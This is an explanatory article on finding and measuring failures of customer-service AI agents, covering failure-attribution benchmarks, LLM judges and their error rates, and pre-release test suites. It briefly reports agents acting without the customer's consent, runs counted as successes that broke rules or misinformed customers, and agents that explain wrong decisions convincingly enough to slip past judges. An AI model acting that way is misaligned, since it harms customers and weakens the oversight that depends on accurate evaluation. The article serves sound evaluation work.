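Suppose the customer first wants to exchange the item. The agent looks up the returns policy at step 3 and gets the old page. It then checks the stock, offers two other colours, corrects her address and works out the postage. At step 18 she asks for a refund instead, and the agent issues it, with the 60-day limit still in its prompt. An engineer who starts at the refund has to read back through 15 steps to reach the search, and the 14 steps in between are all fine. The refund also looks reasonable given what was in the agent's prompt.

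If the limit came from a note that the agent saved in an earlier conversation, the search that caused the error isn't in this trace. Provenance links would connect the payment to the note, and the note to the old page. Such links were rare when Moshkovich and Zeltyn reviewed the field for IBM in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025). They found that few tools effectively captured how an agent's decisions and its tools' behaviour cause the failures that people observe.

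### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Without such links, one option is to give the trace to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which is built from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. Each system is a team of agents answering research-style questions. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team for that run's question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose runs can exceed 100 steps.

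The test needs a definition of the faulty step. Zhang and colleagues imagine replacing the action at step *t* with a correct one and letting the run continue correctly from there. If that turns failure into success, the error at step *t* is decisive. When several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

*t\** = the smallest *t* for which the original run fails and the run corrected at *t* succeeds.

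Three experts spent 84 hours in total applying this definition to the logs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent named the right one 53.5 percent of the time, and the best method for identifying the step named the exact one 14.2 percent of the time. On the algorithm-built teams, whose runs have at most 10 steps, reading the whole log at once was worse than random guessing at finding the step. On the longest Magentic-One runs, accuracy was close to zero with all three methods.

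*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task with data closer to what a monitoring tool stores. It contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces of agents answering questions or fixing software, in which experts marked 841 errors. A model had to find all the errors in a trace, and the joint score counted an error only if the model got both its location and its type right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3 percent on the question-answering traces and 5.0 percent on the software ones. Length was part of the problem, as the software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to process.

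### Do the 2026 results change the picture?

Accuracy has improved a good deal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that Who&When made the task needlessly hard by logging what each agent wrote but not what it read. They judged that at least 21 percent of its cases can't be reliably resolved from such logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs. The main method, an agent that searches the trace on its own, identified the agent at fault in 65.9 percent of runs and the exact step in 30.3 percent. When it could also re-run the system from a suspected step to test its guess, it found the exact step in 33.3 percent.

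In those experiments the model was also given the correct answer to the task, which a shop serving a live customer doesn't have. Without the answer, step accuracy was 26.1 percent, or 27.6 percent with re-running.

When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the system description from the traces, the model's accuracy at finding the faulty step fell from 30 to 17 percent. By default, OpenTelemetry records neither inputs nor outputs, so a model reading those traces would have even less information.

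Newer methods have raised the scores on Who&When too. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backward along the dependencies between steps, reports step accuracies of 46.0 percent on the algorithm-built teams and 29.1 percent on Magentic-One. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, list similar figures as the best published. They also ask how accurate a method can be without reading the run, for instance by always naming the last step.

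| Share of runs with the exact step right | Best guess without reading the run | Best GPT-4o result in Zhang and colleagues | Best published result listed by Naagarajan and Streif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-built teams | 19% (random step) | 26% | 52% |
| Magentic-One | 12% (always the last step) | 9% | 28% |

The best methods now do clearly better than blind guessing. They find the faulty step about half the time on short runs and about three times in ten on long ones. I would not read these numbers as a limit on current models, since *FALAT*'s experiments used models such as MiniMax 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and Chen and colleagues' used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, though *FALAT* reports that a larger model alone didn't reliably solve the problem.

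Finding the agent at fault is much easier than finding the faulty step, partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an extreme example in which GPT-4o, given the full logs of Magentic-One runs, identified the right agent in 59.8 percent of cases and the right step in 6.9 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same gap for every method it compared. It attributes the difficulty of longer runs partly to delayed effects, which put more distance between an error and its symptom.

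A rough answer can still save work. With GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues' all-at-once method came within five steps of the labelled faulty step in 43 percent of the Magentic-One runs, which leaves much less to search when a run has 100 steps. Over the whole set of runs, all three of their methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which may be precise enough for a team deciding which agent to improve first.

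### What counts as the faulty step

High scores can also come from the way people label the runs. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on runs from τ-bench, the simulated airline and shop. On three of their five sets of failures, always naming the last step as the faulty one was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time, better than every method they tried on those sets.

The rule of naming the last step does so well because most of these failures are omissions. The agent gives up and hands the customer to a human, and no single step made success impossible. The label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step after which the goal was out of reach, and found one in only 66, or 11.1 percent. For the same agent, the share was 2.3 percent on shop tasks and 36.4 percent on airline tasks. On the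 failures with a confirmed step, naming the last step did little better than chance. A vendor that advertises 80 percent accuracy at finding faulty steps should therefore be able to say how this rule scores on the same runs.

The refund has a clear cause, but which step counts as faulty depends on the definition. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it is the search, because that is the earliest step whose correction leads to a refusal. Naagarajan and Streif's replay identifies the first change to the database that puts the goal out of reach, which here is the payment. Chen and colleagues add that if a later component has the job of catching an error and misses it, that component is to blame instead. If the shop had installed a date checker that let the refund through, the faulty step would be the checker's, and an engineer would want to know about it as well as the search and the payment.

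A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this by creating the faults. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. However, the inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

Who&When, TraceElephant and Who&When Pro contain only runs already known to have failed. *CatchBench* (2026) notes this about Who&When Pro, which doesn't test whether a method can predict a failure during a run while keeping false alarms within a limit. TRAIL includes traces without errors, but only 4 of 148. A method built to find the faulty step in a failed run may not be able to tell whether a run failed in the first place. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund requests, a prompt that asks for the decisive error would invite the model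 to name one in every conversation, including the 980 that the agent handled correctly.

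## Judging samples of live traffic with a second model

Someone has to know that a conversation went wrong before they can look for the faulty step. Online evaluation tries to identify failed conversations by having an LLM judge add a verdict to the traces of finished ones. The shop would first have to turn on content capture, because the judge can only assess replies that were stored.

### From a stored trace to a verdict

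For the shop, the process would go like this:

1. A scheduled job selects conversations, perhaps a random 1 percent, or every conversation that ended in a payment.
2. The job collects the evidence: the customer's messages, the tool results, the reply, and anything the judge needs for comparison, such as the refund policy.
3. The judge receives the evidence with its criteria and returns a verdict and its reasons. "Was the order within the refund limit on the day of the request?" leaves less to interpretation than "Was this a good answer?"
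4. The job writes the verdict and the reasons into the evaluation fields of the trace, so that a dashboard can chart the failure rate.
5. Failed and doubtful cases go to a person, who can overrule the judge.

In the refund case, the verdict depends on the second step. If the job sends only the trace, the judge relies on the same outdated page the agent used and passes the reply. The same judge, using the same criteria, fails the reply if the job also sends the current policy.

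The shop then has to decide where the job gets the current policy. If the job searches the same index as the agent, it may retrieve the old page again. A dated list of policies that staff maintain separately is a safer source. The dates let the job use the version in force on the day of the conversation. Otherwise the judge would fail old refunds that were legitimate when the agent paid them.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

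A team can let the judge look for evidence instead of preparing it all in advance. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach. An ordinary judge treats the material it receives as complete. That fails when the verdict depends on something in the outside world that the log doesn't record, such as the contents of a file or database, or on a fact that neither the log nor the model contains.

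Under the survey's definition, a judge counts as an agent if it obtains evidence, verifies a specific point or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check, and then uses the result in its verdict. Five copies of a model that vote on an overall score don't qualify. In the refund example, an agent judge could read "$80 is on its way", then query the payment records, look up the order and open the list of policies. It could also catch a payment that never left the shop's account even though the tool had reported it as successful.

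The evidence that these judges are better is mixed. You et al. compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly measure agreement with preferences between answers, which is a weak test of whether a judge can find missing evidence. The survey calls for benchmarks that test this ability better. These judges also cost more to run. Since such a judge is an agent with access to customer records, the shop would want to give it read-only access.

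### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

A judge can apply its criteria badly even when it has the right evidence. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes judges for an agent that handles questions about undelivered cards at the digital bank Nubank. Nubank used the judges to compare versions of the agent before release, but the same problem arises with live conversations. Three analysts labelled each example and explained their decisions, and the team treated the majority label as correct. The team then compared a short hand-written judge prompt with one that an optimisation program had revised using the analysts' explanations.

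| What the judge checked | Always giving the commoner label | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Verification of the customer's input | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Use of card delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The figures are accuracies on held-out test examples. On the second task, the hand-written prompt did worse than giving every case the same label. That task had only 90 examples, about 27 of them in the test set, so the gap between 78 and 89 percent is about three cases. The third result is based on roughly 245 test cases and is more worrying, because the hand-written judge was barely more accurate than no judge. The first column also shows that accuracy can mislead. A program that always gives the more common label is right 78 percent of the time on the second task, but its net detection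 rate is zero.

Gupta and colleagues list several known biases of LLM judges. When a judge compares answers, their order can affect its verdict, but this matters little when it scores one conversation at a time. Judges also tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to text from their own model, and small changes in the wording of the criteria can alter their verdicts. The bias toward text from their own model is a reason not to use the same model as both agent and judge.

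A judge model can also misclassify faults that its criteria don't cover. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its judge could score only three qualities: understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice because it had no category for such faults.

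The notes had no effect because the system's pass-or-fail verdict depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, that verdict flagged nothing, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. The "one in five" in the title therefore reflects this missing connection more than the judge's ability to notice faults. The conversations were also generated for testing and included many of the situations that the system handled worst. The shop could make the same mistake if its judge wrote "refund outside the limit" in the explanation field but its alarm depended only on a politeness score.

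### What the failure rate on a dashboard means

Suppose the shop has connected everything properly and the dashboard shows that the judge failed 14.2 percent of yesterday's conversations. The share that actually went wrong could be higher or lower.

Let *p* be the true share of faulty conversations and *y* the share the judge flags. The judge flags a fraction TPR (the true-positive rate) of the faulty conversations and a fraction FPR (the false-positive rate) of the sound ones, so on average

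*y* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*.

The factor in front of *p* is the net detection rate. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, it is 0.7. If 6 percent of conversations are faulty, the dashboard shows 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 14.2 percent. If the true rate rises to 9 percent, the dashboard shows 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 16.3 percent.

The dashboard reading is far too high in both cases, and it has risen by only about 15 percent while faults have increased by half. If the shop fixed every fault, the judge would still fail 10 percent of conversations.

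### Correcting the reading

A team that knows both error rates can solve the equation for *p*:

*p* = (*y* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With the numbers above, (0.142 − 0.1) / 0.7 returns the 6 percent. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula from medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates.

People estimate the judge's error rates by labeling a set of conversations, called a calibration set, and comparing their labels with the judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both the share of conversations the judge flags and the calibration set. Suppose the shop labels 100 faulty and 100 sound conversations, and the judge scores so much traffic that chance variation in the share it flags is negligible.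 By the paper's variance formula, the corrected rate of 6 percent still has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the shop can't tell whether it has a serious problem or none.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because nearly all conversations are sound. If that rate is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the corrected rate drops from 6 to 4.6 percent. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then devoting the rest of the labelling to whichever kind of case contributes more to the uncertainty. Here that means sound conversations, and with 1,000 of them labelled, the margin shrinks to about 2.6 points.

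For a single estimate, though, this correction is a poor use of reviewers' time. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and simply counted the faults, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points. The correction is more useful when a team can reuse one calibration set for many days of readings.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the human count and uses the judge only to refine it. It compares the share the judge flags in all traffic with the share it flags in the labelled sample, and adjusts the count by part of the difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found it more dependable than the Rogan–Gladen formula in simulations. The gain is modest for a judge like the shop's. At best, 1,000 human labels combined with the judge give an estimate as precise as about 1,290 human labels alone.

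### When the correction breaks

The formula divides by the net detection rate, so a weak judge magnifies any error in the reading. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the standard error grows in proportion to one over that rate. If the reading is one point off, the corrected rate shifts by about 1.4 points when the net rate is 0.7 and by about 14 points when it is 0.07. The formula is undefined when the net rate is zero.

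The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, because with *y* = 0 the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate is. This happened with the pass-or-fail verdict on the coffee agent, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of such a result can reveal the true rate.

The judge's error rates can also change after calibration, which is harder to notice. Suppose the shop releases a new version of its agent that explains wrong decisions more convincingly, so the judge catches only 50 percent of faults instead of 80, while the true fault rate rises from 6 to 9 percent. The share the judge flags falls from 14.2 percent to 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 13.6 percent. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimated fault rate of 5.1 percent, so the dashboard shows an improvement even though faults have increased by half.

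The best evidence that a judge's error rates change between agent versions comes from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026). Li compared judges' verdicts on 35 publicly released coding agents, which formed 20 pairs of versions, with the results of software tests. Correcting the judges' comparisons using error rates from the older version raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted failed work more often when it came from a more capable agent. A follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent showed the same pattern.

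Li's result is observational, and the tests used as ground truth can be wrong. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the benchmark's reward. That judge may have been measuring procedure, while the benchmark measured outcome. Still, a team that reuses old error rates after an upgrade assumes they still hold, which they did not in Li's data.

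Fiedler found a similar failure when two models shared one calibration. On biology questions, the same judge had a net detection rate of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. The shared correction could produce a confident result that ranked the better model lower.

The judge can change too, for instance when a vendor updates the model behind it. Scores can then move even though the answers stay the same, as Yang, Hou and Yang point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). *Who Drifted* (2026) explores how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it scores. A common precaution is to keep a fixed set of labelled conversations and have the judge rescore them periodically. This reveals a change in the judge, but Li stresses that it can't reveal new mistakes the judge makes because of a new agent's output. To find those, people have to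 label some of the new agent's conversations.

### Meta's judges for business agents

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, by two Meta employees (Luo and Gao, 2026), gives the fullest account of such a system in use. The system judges agents that answer customers for many businesses, each with its own catalogue, prices and procedures. "We ship to that address in three days" can be true for one business and false for another, so no general answer key would work.

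When a conversation fails, Meta also needs to know who can fix the problem. A model-capability gap means the agent could have handled the request but didn't, which Meta can fix. A knowledge-coverage gap means the business never supplied the necessary information, so Meta can only ask the business to fix it. The shop's refund case doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the information existed but an old page contradicted it. Meta's system has a separate judge for conflicting data and groups these conflicts with the knowledge gaps.

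Each judge checks one narrow criterion, such as whether the agent followed the required procedure, and returns yes or no with reasons. All the judges use the same versioned store of business facts, so two judges can't score a conversation against different prices. Written rules then combine the judges' outputs to assign the whole conversation one of seven end states. For example, a conversation has a model-capability gap if any of several judges reports a relevant fault, and it counts as "model-capability gap only" if it has no knowledge gap.

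Separate judges make a verdict easier to trace, but false alarms accumulate when any one judge can flag a conversation. If five judges each wrongly flag 3 percent of sound conversations, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag about 14 percent (1 − 0.97⁵). Teams therefore have to measure the combined result as well as each judge.

Meta did this by having people label a sample of live conversations. The first reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict. If the two disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasons and decides. Senior annotators audit some of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. The audits gave the following net detection rates:

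| Audit | Model-capability gaps | Knowledge-coverage gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparator at the last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the first audit, the judges had been in production for over a year. Each component's metrics looked acceptable, but the combined system detected model-capability gaps no better than chance, so its reported rate would have barely changed if those gaps had become rarer or more common. Even when the reported rate moves 0.550 points for each point of true change, a true increase of 3 points appears as only 1.65 points.

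At the last audit, the human comparator was slightly ahead of the judge on model capability and behind it on knowledge coverage. It is unclear exactly who the comparator was, because the paper labels that row "human co-pilot", and Luo and Gao use "co-pilot" elsewhere for people and judges working together. They give no confidence intervals for the differences.

A second series follows one agent in one locale for about four and a half months. The judge's net detection rate rose by 0.55 on model capability and by 0.17 to 0.28 on three other measures, while the human reviewers' rates rose by 0.11 to 0.16. The reviewers still had higher rates than the judge on all four measures, including knowledge coverage. Over the next ten weeks the improvement stopped. Most readings changed by no more than 0.05, and the judge's rate on knowledge coverage fell by 0.07, about two fifths of its earlier gain.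 After that, the reviewers' labels no longer differed from the audit labels. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers had become perfect.

In a separate comparison on two agents, people and judge models together identified completed tasks more accurately than either did alone. On one agent, the combination was 82.1 percent accurate, against 75.6 percent for the judge model and 67.9 percent for people. On the other, it was 81.7 percent accurate, against 75.0 percent for each alone. These differences also lack significance tests.

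Luo and Gao caution that they can't attribute the improvement to any one measure, because Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit samples during the study. Experts also had to correct some of the labels used as ground truth, and all the data come from one company. The near-zero first reading is more useful to other teams than the improvement, because it shows that a judge can run for a year without anyone noticing that its main number carries no information.

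### Rare faults and small samples

Before a judge can catch a fault, the sampling job has to select the conversation. Suppose a company handles 100,000 conversations a day, one in 10,000 contains a particular fault, and the judge scores a random 1 percent. There are then ten faulty conversations a day on average. Each has a 99 percent chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of sampling at least one is

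1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent.

With a TPR of 0.8, the chance that the judge also flags one is about 7.7 percent. That takes 13 days on average, and by then 130 customers have encountered the fault. The FPR of 0.1 produces about 100 false alarms a day, so the first real alarm comes after about 1,300 false ones. To have a 95 percent chance of sampling at least one case within a day, the company would have to judge about 26 percent of its traffic.

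Sampling works much better for common faults. If 6 percent of conversations are faulty, a sample of 1,000 contains about 60 of them. A small random sample can therefore track the overall failure rate, subject to the judge's errors, but still miss a rare, serious fault for weeks.

Choosing conversations by type helps if the team knows which types are likely to contain faults. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations end in a refund and all ten faults are among them. Judging every refund costs twice as much as judging the random sample, but it covers all ten faults. The judge flags about eight of them, along with roughly 200 sound refunds. A reviewer could check these in a day or two. The company would still need the random sample to estimate its overall failure rate and to find unexpected faults in other kinds of conversation.

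### How much checking people still do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked developers how they evaluate their agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot phase. Only 31 of those respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, for which they could choose more than one answer:

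- 74 percent relied on people to check outputs;
- 52 percent used an LLM judge;
- 42 percent used rules.

The percentages correspond to 23, 16 and 13 of the 31 respondents. The respondents weren't a random sample of all teams, because the survey went out through events, a course and professional networks, and every question was optional. Even a random sample of that size would give the first figure a margin of error of about 15 points. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Practice may have changed since late 2025.

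The 74 percent includes experts who check answers during development and employees who approve an agent's proposals before it acts, as well as people who review samples of live traffic. The interviews suggest that people remain so involved because some mistakes are hard to detect quickly. Code can be compiled and tested within minutes, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's care.

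Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases. Two of the teams also had people check a random share of the high-confidence ones. These random checks matter for faults like the refund, which a judge working from the old page would probably pass with high confidence. If people rechecked 1 percent of such passes, the conversation would have a 1 percent chance of reaching a reviewer.

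## Test suites run before release

Running a test suite before release is also called deploy-time evaluation. The team gives a new version of the agent a prepared set of requests and releases it only if it handles enough of them well. This can catch mistakes before they reach customers, while a judge that scores live traffic finds them only afterward.

Testing before release also reduces the work the oracle requires, because the team picks the requests and can determine each correct outcome once, then reuse it. For a refund request on an order that arrived 40 days ago, someone looks up the 30-day limit and records "refuse" as the correct outcome. The team then checks every later version of the agent against that answer.

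### The parts of a test framework

Inspect is an open-source framework from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Promptfoo is an open-source testing tool that also appears in the vendor trial described in a later section. Their terms differ, but test suites have the same parts in both.

| Part | Inspect | Promptfoo | For the refund case |
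|---|---|---|---|
| Test case | A sample with an `input` and a `target` | An entry under `tests` | A request for $80 back after 40 days; the right decision is to refuse |
| Environment | A sandbox | Mock functions in place of the tools | A test copy of the orders and a fake payment tool |
| Agent under test | The solver | The provider | The version the shop wants to release |
| Grader | A scorer | An assertion | A check that no refund went out |
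| Threshold | The team's own script, which reads the score from the log | A minimum pass rate | 95 percent of cases, for example |

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide, the solver can be anything from a single model call to a complete agent, including outside products such as Claude Code.

The test environment matters because an agent's actions can affect real systems. If the shop tested its agent with the real payment tool, each failed run of the refund case would cost $80. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a sandbox as an isolated environment where the framework runs the model's tool calls, to limit the model's access to outside systems. Before a test, testers load the environment with data called the fixture. The shop's fixture would contain some orders, customers and the refund policy.

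In promptfoo, the refund test might look like this (the details are invented):

```
defaultTest:
  provider:
    id: 'promptfoo:simulated-user'
    config:
      maxTurns: 10
tests:
  - vars:
      instructions: >
        Your order A-118 arrived 40 days ago and cost $80.
        You want your money back. Give the order number if asked.
    assert:
      - type: not-trajectory:tool-used
        value: issue_refund
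      - type: llm-rubric
        value: The agent refuses and says that the limit is 30 days.
```

The instructions go to a second model that plays the customer. According to Promptfoo's *Simulated User*, the framework passes messages between the two models until the customer's model writes a stop marker, an error occurs or the conversation reaches its maximum number of turns. The two assertions then grade the result. The first fails if the agent called the refund tool, and the second uses a model to judge the conversation.

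Developers usually connect the suite to the system that builds and releases their software. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* includes one script that stops a release when fewer than 95 percent of cases pass and another that stops it if any case fails. Promptfoo's *Command line* notes that the test command signals failure by default, with exit code 100, if any case fails.

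### What each kind of grader can establish

Graders differ in what they examine, which limits the levels of correctness they can test.

| Grader | What it examines | What it can establish | How it could wrongly pass a refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match | The wording of the reply | Form, and truth if the answer is a short fixed value | The reply mentions the 30-day limit and grants the refund anyway |
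| Tool-call check | The calls and arguments in the trace | Parts of procedure | The trace is missing the span for the refund |
| State check | The database after the conversation | Outcome | The agent refuses every refund, including those the shop owes |
| Model with a rubric | The reply or the whole transcript | Truth and procedure, if it has the right evidence | The rubric contains the old limit |
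| Human review | Whatever the reviewer has time to read | Any level | The reviewer doesn't know the policy has changed |

Text matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* page describes one grader that looks for the expected text anywhere in the output, and another that compares numbers after removing currency signs and thousands separators. Either would work for the question "How many days do I have to return something?", where the answer is 30, but not as well for a refusal, which the agent can word in many ways.

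Comparing meanings instead of words allows for different wording. Promptfoo's *LLM as a judge* recommends it as cheaper and more stable than an LLM judge when a team only needs to know whether two texts mean the same thing. It advises setting the pass mark with labelled paraphrases first. The shop should include some near misses among them, because "you have 30 days" and "you have 60 days" would probably score as very close in meaning.

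Tool-call checks use the trace. Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* lists checks for whether the agent called a tool, the order of its calls and their arguments. These checks vary in strictness. `tool-call-f1` compares only the names of the tools, so it would score an $800 refund on an $80 order the same as an $80 refund, a difference the argument check would catch.

A model with a rubric can grade open-ended replies. Inspect's grader puts the question, the agent's answer and the criterion into a template, sends it to a grading model and searches the response for a grade (UK AI Security Institute, *Custom Scorers*). Promptfoo has a similar grader that works from a summary of the trace. Promptfoo's *Model graded* recommends it for checking whether an agent completed its task rather than just writing a plausible last sentence.

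Models that grade test answers make the same kinds of errors as models that judge live traffic, but the test author can make grading easier by putting the right answer in the criterion. With a criterion such as "The right decision is to refuse, because the limit is 30 days", the model only has to compare the agent's decision with the stated one, rather than work out what the policy requires. Teams also have reason to choose the grading model deliberately, because judges tend to favour text from their own model, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial the model under test grades its own answers by default.

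People can apply all of these criteria and notice problems that no criterion covers, but they are slow. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 test runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of that length takes more than 40 minutes to read. Reviewers' time is usually better spent writing test cases, reading failed runs and labelling examples to check the model graders. Gupta and colleagues, who built the support agents at Nubank, say a few hundred good labels are enough for an effective model grader.

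### State checks in τ-bench and its successor

A state check tests what the agent changed, regardless of what it said. τ-bench, the simulated airline and shop from earlier sections, made this approach well known. After each conversation, the benchmark compares the database with the correct final version. It also checks whether the agent told the customer what she needed to know. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the same rule for the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, where a run succeeds only if both checks pass.

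Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telephone company whose customers have tools of their own. If a customer's phone is in airplane mode, the agent can't switch it off and has to talk her through it. Each task consists of three kinds of function:

1. Initialisation functions create the problem, for example by turning on airplane mode.
2. Solution functions fix it, using only tools available to the agent or the customer.
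3. Assertion functions test the final state, for example whether the phone has service.

Combining such pieces gave 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected 114.

On the new tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 34 percent of the time, o4-mini 42 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 percent. These models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about agents built on current models. The results of a second experiment are more relevant today. The agent's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher when it controlled the customer's tools as well as its own, so a large share of the failures came from guiding the customer, not from working out the solution. A shop could use the same comparison to find out whether its agent misunderstands the refund rules or handles conversations badly.

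The two benchmarks also use different kinds of state check. τ-bench compares the whole database, which catches unwanted side effects but requires a single correct ending, so its instructions to customers are written to leave only one acceptable solution. Assertions allow several routes to success, but they miss any damage outside the conditions they test. An agent that restored a customer's mobile data and needlessly switched on paid roaming would pass an assertion that only checked for a connection.

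Neither method shows how the agent reached the final state. Cao and colleagues found this weakness on τ-bench, where runs that counted as successes often broke a rule or misinformed the customer. Tasks in τ²-bench can use two further checks. One looks for the expected tool calls, and the other tests a statement about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". The first would not have caught the airline agent that changed the payment method without asking, because the customer's consent is not a tool call and the check doesn't rule out extra calls. Checking a rule such as "the customer agreed before the change" requires a grader that reads the conversation.

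Refusals are hard to test with state checks. In the refund case, the correct final state is an unchanged database, which is also what an agent leaves behind if it crashes, misunderstands the request or refuses every refund. The shop should pair this case with one in which the order arrived 20 days ago and the correct state includes an $80 refund, so that an agent has to apply the limit to pass both.

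### When the grader is wrong

A faulty grader can be wrong in the same way on every run, so repeating the test doesn't reveal the error. For example, a custom grader in Inspect that returns the word "pass" scores every case zero unless the developer specifies how to convert the word into a number. A team would notice this fault quickly, because the suite would block every release.

Faults that let bad versions through are harder to notice. In the 95 percent script, Promptfoo divides the passes by the passes plus the failures, leaving out cases that ended in an error. If 200 cases produce 95 passes, 5 failures and 100 errors, the script calculates a pass rate of 95 percent and reports no problem. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's example for Inspect records a case as unscored and leaves it out of the average when the grading model's verdict is unreadable. If this happens mainly in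 long, confused conversations, the average mostly reflects the easier ones. With both tools, the team also needs to check how many cases received a verdict.

Checks that something did not happen are especially likely to pass when they should fail. The refund test above passes if promptfoo finds no call to `issue_refund` in the trace. But the agent could have made the call without promptfoo finding it, because the tool produced no span or the span stores its name under an attribute promptfoo doesn't recognise. Checking the test database directly for a refund on order A-118 would be safer.

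The best precaution is to test the grader on cases where the correct verdict is known. Barres and colleagues automatically checked each telephone task they generated to confirm that the assertions held after all the solution functions had run, and that the problem remained unsolved until then. The first check finds tasks that no agent could pass, and the second finds tasks that an agent could pass without doing the work. The shop could similarly save two conversations, one with a correct refusal and one with the wrong refund, and run every grader on both whenever it changes the suite.

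### Why one run per case is not enough

A model chooses each word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable candidate, so the same prompt should give the same output, but with hosted models it often doesn't.

The reason is that computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0 if the computer adds first, because the 1 is lost in rounding, and as 1 if it subtracts first. A hosted service processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds up numbers inside the model. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change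 which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the text then continues from that word. In an agent, a different word in a search query can bring back different documents and lead to a different decision.

Even a perfectly repeatable test would show only one of the ways the agent might respond. If the live agent runs at a higher temperature, the team should test it at that temperature and run each case several times. Promptfoo has a `--repeat` option for this, and Inspect calls the repetitions epochs. Each repetition should get new replies from the model, because reusing stored replies doesn't measure variation. Promptfoo's sample release script stores replies to save money.

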